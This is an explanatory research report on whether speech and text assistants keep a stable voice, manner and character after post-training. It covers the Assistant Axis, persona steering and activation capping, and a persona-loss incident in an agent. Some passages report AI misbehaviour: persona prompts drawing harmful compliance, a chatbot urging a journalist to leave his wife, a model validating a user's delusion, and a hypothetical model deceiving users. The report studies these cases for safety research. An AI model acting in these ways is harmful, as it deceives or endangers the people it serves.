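# Assistant identity in speech models pretrained to imitate any speaker

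## How a speech model predicts a speaker, and what a stable assistant would mean

A speech language model is a neural network that learns to predict recorded speech a small piece at a time, much as a text model learns to predict the next word. The recordings come from a very large number of people, and after this first stage the model can continue speech from almost any of them. For example, it can take a few seconds of an audiobook and continue in the same reader's voice, or extend a recording of a debate. Developers then train the model further so that it answers as one assistant, usually in one voice. It is unclear whether this second stage gives the model a lasting voice and character or only makes one speaker the most likely among the many it can still produce.

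Pretraining comes first and produces a base model, which continues whatever audio or text it receives. This report calls all later training post-training. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled speech, then supervised fine-tuning on particular tasks or instructions. The stages differ greatly in size. *MiMo-Audio* (Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, 2025) reports pretraining on more than 100 million hours of speech. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), which describes a spoken-dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai, lists a million pretraining steps and 30,000 steps of instruction tuning. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, was at least fifteen times smaller during instruction tuning. These proportions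 make it plausible that much of the base model survives post-training, but they do not prove it, because small changes to the weights can alter behaviour a great deal.

### From sound to tokens

A recording at 24 kHz contains 24,000 numbers per second, far too many for a language model to predict one by one, so a neural codec compresses them first. Moshi's codec, Mimi, turns each 80-millisecond frame of sound into a vector, then replaces the vector with a few codes from fixed lists called codebooks, each holding 2,048 standard vectors. The codec picks the entry closest to the vector, subtracts it, and repeats the process on the remainder with the next codebook, a method called residual vector quantisation. Mimi uses a chain of seven such codebooks alongside one separate codebook, which gives eight codes per frame, or 100 codec tokens per second. The same second of English takes three or four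 tokens as text. A decoder turns the codes back into sound.

During Mimi's training, Défossez and colleagues pushed the separate codebook to match the output of WavLM, a network that learns general features of speech from unlabelled recordings, so that the codebook's codes would follow the linguistic content. These codes are called semantic tokens. Codes from the other codebooks are called acoustic tokens, and they carry the detail that a listener needs to hear a particular person in a particular room.

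Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, tested how far this division holds. They kept the semantic tokens of real recordings, had a model generate new acoustic tokens to go with them, and ran a classifier trained to tell 291 speakers apart. It identified the original speaker in 3.2% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. When the recordings were only compressed and decompressed, it was right every time. The words mostly survived the replacement, with a speech recogniser making errors on 6.0% of them, against 2.5% for the originals. The researchers also listened to the regenerated versions and found that rhythm and intonation varied little between them. The semantic tokens thus seem to carry some of the manner of speaking, while the acoustic tokens carry almost all of the voice.

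Later measurements also show that semantic tokens keep little of the speaker's voice. *MiMo-Audio* reports that English speech rebuilt from the tokens of GLM-4-Voice, which discard most acoustic detail, scores only 0.12 for similarity to the original speaker, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Xiaomi's own tokenizer, designed to keep that detail, scores 0.85. But semantic tokens do retain some information about the speaker. In *Salmon*, Maimon, Roth and Adi (2024) built pairs of recordings with identical words, one with a single speaker throughout and one in which the speaker changes midway. A model should assign the first a higher probability. Models of the TWIST family, which use only semantic tokens, did so in about 70% of pairs, well above the 50% expected by chance.

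### Why prediction requires a guess about the speaker

A language model assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole recording is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training lowers the average of −log p over the recordings, so the model is penalized whenever it gives a low probability to what came next. If the context contains ten seconds of a low, hoarse voice, the acoustic tokens of the next frame are much more likely to be those of a low, hoarse voice than of any other. A model that ignored this would have a higher loss in every frame, and with Mimi, this would affect seven of the eight tokens per frame. Training on the recordings therefore pushes the model to track speakers, even without speaker labels.

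*Llama-Mimi* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well its model preserved a speaker's voice depended on how much the training objective rewarded it. The model predicts Mimi's tokens in one long sequence, and the experiment measured how closely its continuation of a three-second recording matched the original speaker. Similarity was 0.20 with two codebooks, 0.35 with four and 0.47 with eight. Retraining the four-codebook model with errors on semantic tokens weighted a hundred times as heavily as errors on acoustic ones lowered similarity from 0.35 to 0.20, while a language model's rating of what the continuations said rose from 3.0 to 3.9 out of 10.

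Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, found something similar on a larger scale. Across 64 models of different sizes, those with lower prediction loss had higher speaker similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger models trained on more data improve at nearly everything, and word accuracy rose alongside speaker similarity.

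There is a convenient way to write down what such a model would do if it tracked speakers explicitly:

P(next | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) · P(next | s, context)

Here s stands for a possible speaker. The first factor is the probability that speaker s is the one talking, given everything heard so far. The second is the probability that this speaker would produce the next piece of audio. The prediction is an average over speakers, weighted by the first factor.

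Base models behave as this picture predicts in at least two respects. First, with no prompt, AudioLM produces a different speaker in each sample, as expected if it draws from all the speakers in its training recordings. Given three seconds of a person it has never heard, it continues in that person's voice, and the classifier of Borsos and colleagues recognised the speaker in 92.6% of continuations. *Generative Pre-trained Speech Language Model with Efficient Hierarchical Transformer* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two behaviours in another model. Second, Hsu and colleagues tracked the prediction loss through recordings with an abrupt acoustic break, such as a new speaker midway, and found that in the stronger models the loss jumps at the break and the increase soon fades. The formula implies this pattern, because its weights shift after the new speaker begins. However,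 a simpler network that only carries forward the sound of the last half-second, with no representation of a person, would produce the same pattern.

It also follows that a speech model cannot predict an answer without predicting somebody saying it. Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*, faced this problem when they wanted the probability of a word regardless of how it was spoken. The model gives each spoken version a different probability, depending on the speaker, the recording and the room. They therefore generated 500 spoken versions of each sentence with a multi-voice text-to-speech system and took a weighted average of the model's probabilities for them. A text model assigns a probability to the word directly, whoever might be imagined as its author.

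### An invented example of a slip

Suppose, purely for illustration, that only two speakers are in play: the assistant and the user who is talking to it. Post-training has set the odds that the next stretch of the assistant's turn will be in the user's voice at 1 to 1,000. Now half a second of stray audio comes out which fits the user's voice 10,000 times better than the assistant's. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by this factor:

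(1 / 1,000) × 10,000 = 10 / 1

The user's voice is now ten times as likely as the assistant's, a probability of about 91%. The model's output becomes part of its context, so the slip will probably continue into the next half-second. If that half-second fits the user's voice equally well, the odds rise to 100,000 to 1.

Audio can easily reach a factor of 10,000. Half a second is 50 of Mimi's tokens, so each token only has to fit the user's voice 1.2 times better on average. The same half-second holds about two text tokens, and each would have to fit one author a hundred times better than another. The example also implies that such slips would be rare if the model drew its output exactly from the mixture. Its own output could not then move the odds on average, and a swing of this size could occur in at most about one conversation in 900.

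This is how an assistant might work if it were one speaker among many in a general predictor, but a trained network need not compute this way. The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any model once the speakers are defined, so it doesn't show what mechanism the network uses. Post-training could link the assistant's turn to one particular voice so firmly that stray audio never changes it.

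### Voice, manner and character

The word "identity" covers three things that can change separately. Voice is the set of features by which a listener or a program recognises a speaker, above all timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note. Manner is how something is said: emotion, accent, volume and speed. Character is who the speaker presents itself as, including its role, its knowledge of itself, its values and its typical conduct. An actor, for example, can play several characters in the same voice. A model's assistant persona is the character that post-training teaches it to present by default. Drift is an unrequested change in voice, manner or character during a conversation.

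Voice is the easiest to measure. A speaker-verification model, built to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, turns each recording into a vector called a speaker embedding. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors a and b:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) examined what these vectors contain by trying to predict properties of a recording from them. The vectors predicted average pitch and measures of voice quality well, but predicted speech rate, the length of sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness poorly. This is useful here because it means the score mostly measures voice rather than manner.

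Speaker verification also has weaknesses. Carbonneau and colleagues divided recordings of one person into two groups and measured how often verification models confused them, using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. For random groups the rate was 50%, as it should be when both come from one speaker. When they put the short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other, it fell to between 30% and 39%, so the models partly distinguished the groups even though the speaker was the same. Moderate noise could lower the rate further. The typical range of scores also varies between verification models, so a value such as 0.47 means little without knowing what two genuine recordings of the same person would score.

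*Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 verification models with listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of different speakers sound. A model's verification accuracy was almost unrelated to its agreement with the listeners (a correlation of 0.07). Speaker similarity is therefore good at showing that one speaker has replaced another, but much less reliable for measuring a slight, gradual change.

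Speaker-verification models judge whether a voice stays the same better than human listeners or general audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in words. In tests by Hsu and colleagues on the speaker-change pairs from *Salmon*, a verification model picked out the consistent recording every time, where human listeners had done so 91.5% of the time. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), a benchmark of 1,818 dialogue samples, found that general audio-language models often misjudged whether a speaker stayed the same across turns. When they also had the other party's words as text, they could miss even a switch from a man's voice to a woman's.

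Manner has to be measured in other ways. Speed and volume can be computed from the signal, while emotion and accent require a classifier or human raters. In one version of Maimon and colleagues' paired test, the speaker stays the same but the emotion changes halfway through one of the recordings. Humans chose the consistent recording in 97% of pairs, and the best model in the original comparison chose it in 73.5%. Character shows mainly in the words, so the usual method is to transcribe the assistant's answers and have people or a text model judge what it calls itself, what it claims to know, and which requests it refuses.

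This difference in instruments makes speech a more direct test than prose. A written sentence such as "The shop closes at six" could come from almost anyone, so showing that a text assistant has become somebody else takes many sentences and a good deal of interpretation. When the same sentence is spoken, every moment except the silences is evidence about who is talking, and a separate program can score it. The classifier in *AudioLM* worked on one-second windows. In the *Salmon* pairs, the change of speaker leaves no trace in the transcript, and a system that first converted the audio to text scored 52%, close to chance. The advantage applies to voice and only partly to manner, and character is no easier to test in a speech model than in a text model.

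### Two views of the assistant

Two accounts of what post-training achieves, both from the debate about text assistants, can be restated in terms of speakers. On the stable-identity view, post-training gives the model a default speaker that persists across contexts. On the thin-mask view, the model still predicts arbitrary speakers, and the assistant is only its most likely prediction of who talks next. The two views lead to different expectations in four situations.

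| Situation | Stable-identity view | Thin-mask view |
|---|---|---|
| The user talks at length in a distinctive voice | The assistant's voice does not move towards the user's, and a brief slip corrects itself | Slips are rare, go towards voices present in the context, and persist once they begin |
| The conversation grows long | Voice, manner and character stay near their starting point | Drift follows what the context contains, whether the user's speech or the assistant's own lapses |
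| A new voice prompt (a short recording that sets the voice) replaces the old one | The default resists, or the timbre changes and the character stays | The model adopts the new speaker as readily as the old, and manner or character may change along with the voice |
| Developers train the model further on another speaker | The default yields slowly, and unrelated traits stay in place | A little data moves the default a long way, and earlier speakers remain easy to bring back |

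None of these tests is decisive alone. If post-training taught the model to obey voice prompts, obeying them is part of what the assistant does, so it is little evidence about whether the assistant is stable. A change in character when the prompt was supposed to change only the voice is more informative. The significance of a change after further training depends on how much training it took, since enough training will change any network.

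Under the thin-mask view, an assistant does not have to wear off during a long conversation. Ten minutes of speech in the assistant's own voice are strong evidence that the speaker is the assistant, and should keep the model predicting it. A change during a long conversation can also have a purely technical cause. Moshi's context covers about four minutes of audio, after which the model can no longer use the opening of the conversation. Losing the opening may suddenly change an assistant that depended on an instruction or recording there, but should not affect one whose identity is in the model's weights.

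The difference between the two views is a matter of degree. If post-training had set the odds in the invented example at 1 to 1 trillion, the same stray half-second would have left them at 1 to 100 million, and no listener would have noticed anything. A mask fixed that firmly behaves like a face in ordinary use. The two views lead to different predictions only under stronger pressure, when the foreign voice in the context is longer, closer to the assistant's own, or backed by an instruction. A low rate of slips is therefore less informative than what happens after a slip, especially whether the model returns to the assistant's voice.

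An assistant's voice, manner and character may well differ in how stable they are. Post-training data often use one voice across many moods and topics, which would tend to fix the voice more firmly than the manner. *AudioLM* also provides evidence that timbre and intonation are largely encoded in different tokens, so one could stay stable while the other changes. If a separate module with a single fixed voice turns the words into sound, the voice will stay the same even if the character of the model that produced the words changes.

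## Text assistants and the base models beneath them

Text assistants have a character and a writing style but no voice, so research on them can answer only part of the question. It is still the best place to start, because researchers can compare a base text model with the assistant developers made from it and record the network's internal activity while it answers.

### Four accounts of post-training

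In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a base model is a simulator. The model resembles the laws of physics, which apply everywhere and have no aims. The characters it simulates, which janus called simulacra, resemble the things that move under those laws, and they can have aims. In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT in Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*. He argued that penalising the model for simulating bad characters makes it simulate good ones, until it "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. In his view, ChatGPT is playing a character when it describes itself as a machine learning model, just as it would be if it spoke as Darth Vader, although the description happens to be accurate.

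One weakness of this account is that the training objective rewards accurate prediction, which doesn't guarantee that the network predicts by simulating anyone. A more serious objection is that post-training may do more than change which character appears. If it did only that, a post-trained model should behave like a base model whenever the assistant is not speaking, but in some experiments, described below, it does not.

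Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related proposal in *Nature* in 2023. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), they argue that role play and simulation are useful perspectives for understanding how language models behave. But these perspectives rule out very little, since a model that never left the assistant's role and one that left it the first time it was pushed to would both count as playing a role.

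Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, was more concerned with what the character consists of. The essay *the void* (2025) starts from the fact that when developers first had a model write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, its training text contained no such assistant to imitate. The developers supplied a short list of traits, and the model had to fill in the rest from whatever people had written about AI. Later models also learned from text about the earlier ones. In the online discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist added that most or all of the prominent traits of today's assistants are either things people chose early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or the model's attempts to fill a gap.

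One reader of *the void* replied that the essay underrates post-training. The reader argued that if a model could present only a good persona or a bad one, more pretraining text about misbehaving AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude. Another reader objected that many different characters would behave well during training, so post-training can exert enormous pressure without selecting among them. This objection seems right for traits that training rarely touches, but less convincing for traits that it constantly reinforces, such as the assistant's name.

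The most damaging objection to the essay concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the quality of its outputs. A commenter gave the example of a model that had learned to steer every story towards a wedding party. Such a model no longer has to guess how the story ends and can write towards the wedding from the start. If post-training has done the same to the assistant's lines, the model writes them with a settled purpose, and the essay is wrong to describe it as a predictor guessing at a vague character. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants seem to be getting less coherent as models become more capable. This later impression points the other way, but it is one reader's judgement and not a measurement.

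Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most developed account, *The Persona Selection Model*, on 23 February 2026. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim that this idea is new, and they cite all three earlier accounts, but their version does predict what a given piece of training will do. The assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give the trained answer to the question. For example, a model trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts in the same training data explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then no sign of malice.

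Persona selection is hard to refute because contrary evidence can so easily be explained away. Models sometimes state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, or comply with a harmful request because it includes a string of near-gibberish. No human character behaves like this. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability or to faults in the model that corrupt its portrayal of the assistant. Both explanations are plausible, but any strange behaviour could be explained in the same way.

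They are also unsure whether the assistant's character explains everything the system does. If developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to present a character who knows about them and lies. It could also learn to switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In that case no character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive the user, and the text might not reveal the switch.

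These accounts all assume that a base model can write as almost anyone, but they differ on what post-training adds. On the simulator account, it adds only a strong preference for one character. According to nostalgebraist, it adds a character with most of the content missing. Marks and colleagues think it also refines the character, and they leave open whether it creates goals that belong to no character. The simulator account is close to the thin-mask view. Persona selection is compatible with that view and with its alternative, because the selection may be loose or almost permanent, and finding out which requires measurement.

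### What survives of the base model

Much of the base model remains after post-training. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, usually still work when they are trained on a base model and applied to its post-trained version. Post-training creates some new features, often connected with refusals or with questions about the model's emotions. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, the new features were less than 1% of the total.

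Post-trained models also still write like base models outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", with nothing to mark them as a user's message, it wrote the closing lines of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for computer code, as though the request were part of the file. Similar behaviour can occur inside the chat format. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a user's message consisting of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, with a long stretch of Python code. These are the nearest equivalents in text to a speech model switching to another voice, and they favour the thin-mask view that the model reverts to general prediction once the context stops looking like a conversation with an assistant.

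Other tests show that post-training also affects text well outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given. One was a probability problem, a kind of task the model prefers, and the other was a request to help poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

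A model that only predicted what the user would write next would not be expected to favour one side of the coin, so this result counts against the strictest form of the thin-mask view. It does not show a well-defined identity either, because the assistant's preferences have spread into the user's lines, and a model that firmly distinguished the speakers would have kept them out. Marks and colleagues mention several possible explanations, which the experiment cannot distinguish, including that the assistant's traits leak into every character the model writes and that the model itself has acquired preferences.

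### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant persona in the internal activity of three post-trained models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, and so gave 1,200 answers per role.

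Another language model sorted the answers into those that fully played the role, those that partly played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that did not play it. The researchers discarded the last group. For the remaining answers, they recorded the role-playing model's activations at a middle layer, meaning the vector of numbers that the layer passes to the next one at each token. They averaged these vectors over all the tokens in a role's answers, keeping full and partial performances separate and dropping any group of fewer than ten answers. Each role could therefore produce two vectors, one or none, and the 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model. The researchers obtained the default assistant's vector from another 1,200 answers, given under neutral instructions or none.

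Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models: the roles' positions along it correlated at above 0.92 between models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were towards the other. The default assistant was within 3% of the range from one end. On the other leading directions it was somewhere in the middle.

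This suggested a direct definition. At each layer, the Assistant Axis v is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its current activations onto v, and a high value means the model is close to its default. The axis is similar to the leading direction from the previous step, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The researchers recommend the difference of averages because the leading direction might represent something else in another model.

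To check that the axis affects behaviour, they added multiples of v to the activations while the models were answering, a technique known as steering. Without steering, Qwen gave its name as "Qwen" even when the system prompt cast it as a debugger. When they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma. Without steering, prompts that told the models to become a character willing to help with something harmful succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant reduced this significantly.

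In one of two tests on base models, Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma process answers written by the post-trained version, and found nearly identical main directions in the two models. This shows that the base model can tell the same characters apart. Since the post-trained model wrote the answers, the test doesn't show which character the base model would present when writing its own text.

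The other, more revealing test took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. As steering towards the assistant increased, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions also became friendlier and kinder. This suggests that the axis in a base model corresponds roughly to a helpful human professional, and that post-training adds the association with being an AI. The result is good evidence for persona selection and against the idea that post-training builds an assistant from nothing.

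### Which conversations move the model

A chatbot's character can change a great deal during a conversation without anyone steering its activations. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes the journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told him it wanted to hack other computers and urged him to leave his wife. Lu and colleagues studied such changes systematically by having three other language models take turns playing the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each with up to 15 turns, and gave the assistant no system prompt.

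All three models stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations but moved far towards the other end of the axis in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern held whichever model played the user.

The researchers also found that technical questions, practical how-to questions, and requests for a checklist or for edits to a draft, such as tightening a paragraph, kept the model near the assistant. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability moved it away, as did requests for writing in a particular author's voice and demands that it reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience is like.

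These results show which messages matter but not why. One plausible explanation is that a message is evidence about whom the user is addressing. People ask an assistant for a checklist, but they usually confide in a friend, and they only ask what an experience is like if they think somebody is having it. Post-training data probably also contain many more requests for checklists than confessions, which would leave the assistant's behaviour less settled in emotional conversations. Therapy as a topic is unlikely to be the cause by itself, because steering base models towards the assistant made them describe therapists more often. The problem seems to arise when the user wants a companion and the model takes on that role.

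From the content of a user's message alone, the researchers could predict between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. The thin-mask view predicts this dependence on context, but it also predicts that a slip will persist once it has begun, and there was little sign of that. The evidence isn't clean, because each user message was itself a response to the conversation so far.

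Some of the study's best evidence that a model returns to its default comes from one conversation with Qwen. The user first told it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped sharply. The user then mixed requests for unethical information with ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of the ordinary questions, Qwen was back in its usual range, although nobody had told it to stop being a broker. In half of the reruns, it refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport.

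### Holding the model in place

Drift along the axis can be harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. It complied more often when the role had moved it further from the assistant. The correlation between distance and compliance ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. Distance explains only part of this, since "demon" led to more compliance than "angel" even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

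They therefore tried activation capping, which stops the model's position on the axis from falling below a fixed floor. At each token, the activations h of a layer change as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the floor. Suppose, for illustration, that v has length 1, the floor is 5 and the position is 3. The minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the new position is 5. If the position were 6, the minimum would be 0 and nothing would change. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is roughly the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and reported no capping results for Gemma.

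Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to try to elicit harmful behaviour. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. Capping also changed the model's responses when the researchers replayed troubling conversations. In one, a simulated user believed they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped Qwen assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real", while the capped version hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

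The large benefit of an outside constraint supports the researchers' conclusion that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the assistant. But about 40% of the harmful responses remained, which suggests that the assistant's character is more than a position on one line. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. It kept its values even though its role had changed, so parts of a model's character can change separately. All of these results come from mid-sized models without reasoning training, and language models played the users in nearly all the long conversations.

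### Where long conversations end up

Having two copies of a model talk to each other shows how the model behaves when the context contains only its own kind of text. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one copy arguing in favour and the other against. They converted each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Replies from different models started in the same region, but each model's replies moved towards a separate area as the debates went on. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractors, meaning states in which a conversation tends to settle regardless of its topic.

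The score they use to show that the areas are separate is weaker evidence than it appears. For each model A, it divides the mean squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own final replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. However, their definitions imply that

score(A) = 1 + (W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²) / W_A

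where W is the spread of a model's final replies around their centre μ. The score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. All but one of the models scored below 2.4. Better support comes from their control experiments. The pattern remained when both copies were neutral discussants with no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in comparable areas.

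Ko and Geiping recount a more extreme case that Anthropic had described in 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's positive tendencies, so a small bias grows with every turn. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

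An attractor that is specific to a model and recurs across topics looks like a stable trait, and to that extent it supports the stable-identity view. But the conversations began in a region common to all the models, so the stable part is the place each model drifts to, which may be quite unlike the assistant its developers intended. A partner's text can also change where a model ends up, which fits the thin-mask view.

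### An agent that lost its system prompt

In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, which ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped behaving as Paul. The software sent it scheduled messages, called heartbeats, with instructions to check whether anything needed attention. After a series of these, its user greeted it on the chat service Discord. The agent replied that it had no direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* and based a series of experiments on it.

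A fault in the harness, the software that connects the model to its user and tools, caused the failure. The harness put the description of the persona, Paul, in the system prompt when a session started but left it out each time the session resumed. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read what it had said as Paul. Repetition had seemed the obvious cause, since many automated exchanges might gradually have displaced the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 trials that kept the description in the system prompt throughout, including an exact replay of the incident.

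Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with and without the description on later turns. None of the 20 sessions with it showed any failure, compared with 37 of the 40 without it. All ten sessions with only one heartbeat showed a failure, and fifteen heartbeats were no worse. Putting the description back restored Paul within the same conversation in all five attempts. But when a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul, replaced the heartbeat before the test, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description. The conversation and the heartbeat differed in content as well as in who was talking, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

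Some failures did not show in the agents' ordinary replies. When the user's message did not address Paul by name, the agents without the description answered normally, but when asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude. After the user corrected agents that had denied being Paul, about a third returned to normal conversation. Fraile Navarro asked 18 such agents whom the user was talking to, and only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. These last figures use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave almost the same contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

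Fraile Navarro concludes that a model can represent a persona without enacting it. A model represents a persona when information about it is available in the context and can influence the model's answers. It enacts the persona when its "I" refers to that persona. The agents that called themselves Claude still had Paul's words and history in their context, just as a biographer knows a great deal about a person without claiming to be that person. One automated message outweighed a long record of Paul's replies, which is surprising on the simplest thin-mask view because that record should be strong evidence that the next reply is Paul's too.

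Fraile Navarro interprets the result as a return to the identity that the model acquired in training. This would favour the stable-identity view for Claude and show that a persona added by a developer is easily lost. However, removing Paul's description only shortened the system prompt from 44,654 characters to 27,478, leaving the harness's own text, which may be part of the reason the agents called themselves Claude. A test with an empty system prompt would separate the two explanations, and a test on other companies' models would show whether the effect is general.

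### Why none of this measures a voice

Lu and colleagues found their axis in models that had never produced sound. It contrasts an assistant with ghosts and bards, not a low voice with a high one. Ko and Geiping's embeddings and Fraile Navarro's question about identity also depend only on written words, which have no timbre.

The vocabulary of text research can hide this. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a proposal for judging whether an AI system remains the same interlocutor over time, uses "voice continuity" for both manner (consistent register and tone) and character (consistent positions on facts and values). It treats the system's declared identity and role as something that can fail independently, which fits the silent failures in Paul's case.

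Speech adds another way for these parts to separate. If a spoken version of Paul lost its description but kept its voice, it could say "I'm Claude" in the voice its user knew as Paul's, and a speaker-verification model would detect no change. An assistant could also keep its name, its values and its place on the Assistant Axis but answer in the user's voice, which would not show up in a transcript.

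## MiMo-Audio: a base model that continues any speaker, and its assistant version

Google's AudioLM was an early demonstration, in 2022, of a model continuing unfamiliar speakers, and its continuations passed tests by both human listeners and a classifier. Borsos and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts, then asked ten people to judge ten-second samples. The listeners knew that the first three seconds were real and had to decide whether a person or the model had produced the other seven. They were right in 51.2% of 1,000 ratings, which is statistically no better than guessing. A version trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the voice and room acoustics of a four-second prompt but often babbled, so a model can continue a speaker's voice without producing sensible speech.

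Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained a base model, MiMo-Audio-7B-Base, and then made it into an assistant, MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct, a step Borsos and colleagues did not take with AudioLM. *MiMo-Audio*, the company's report dated 19 September 2025, describes the training of both. Readers can therefore compare one network before and after post-training, although Xiaomi did not set out to compare the two versions' voices.

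### How the model carries a voice

MiMo-Audio's codec resembles Moshi's but preserves more of the speaker's voice. It divides sound into 25 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, or 200 tokens per second. *MiMo-Audio* reports a speaker similarity of 0.85 for rebuilt English speech, compared with 0.74 for Moshi's codec with the same number of codes per frame. This score is a rough ceiling on how closely the model can reproduce any speaker, since the model can only produce what its codes can express.

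Two hundred tokens per second would still overload the language model. A small network called the patch encoder therefore packs each patch of four frames, or 160 milliseconds of sound, into one vector. The language model reads these vectors along with ordinary text tokens and produces a vector for the next patch. Another small network, the patch decoder, turns that vector into the patch's 32 codes. The decoder has no access to earlier patches, so any information that keeps the voice consistent from one patch to the next has to be in that single vector.

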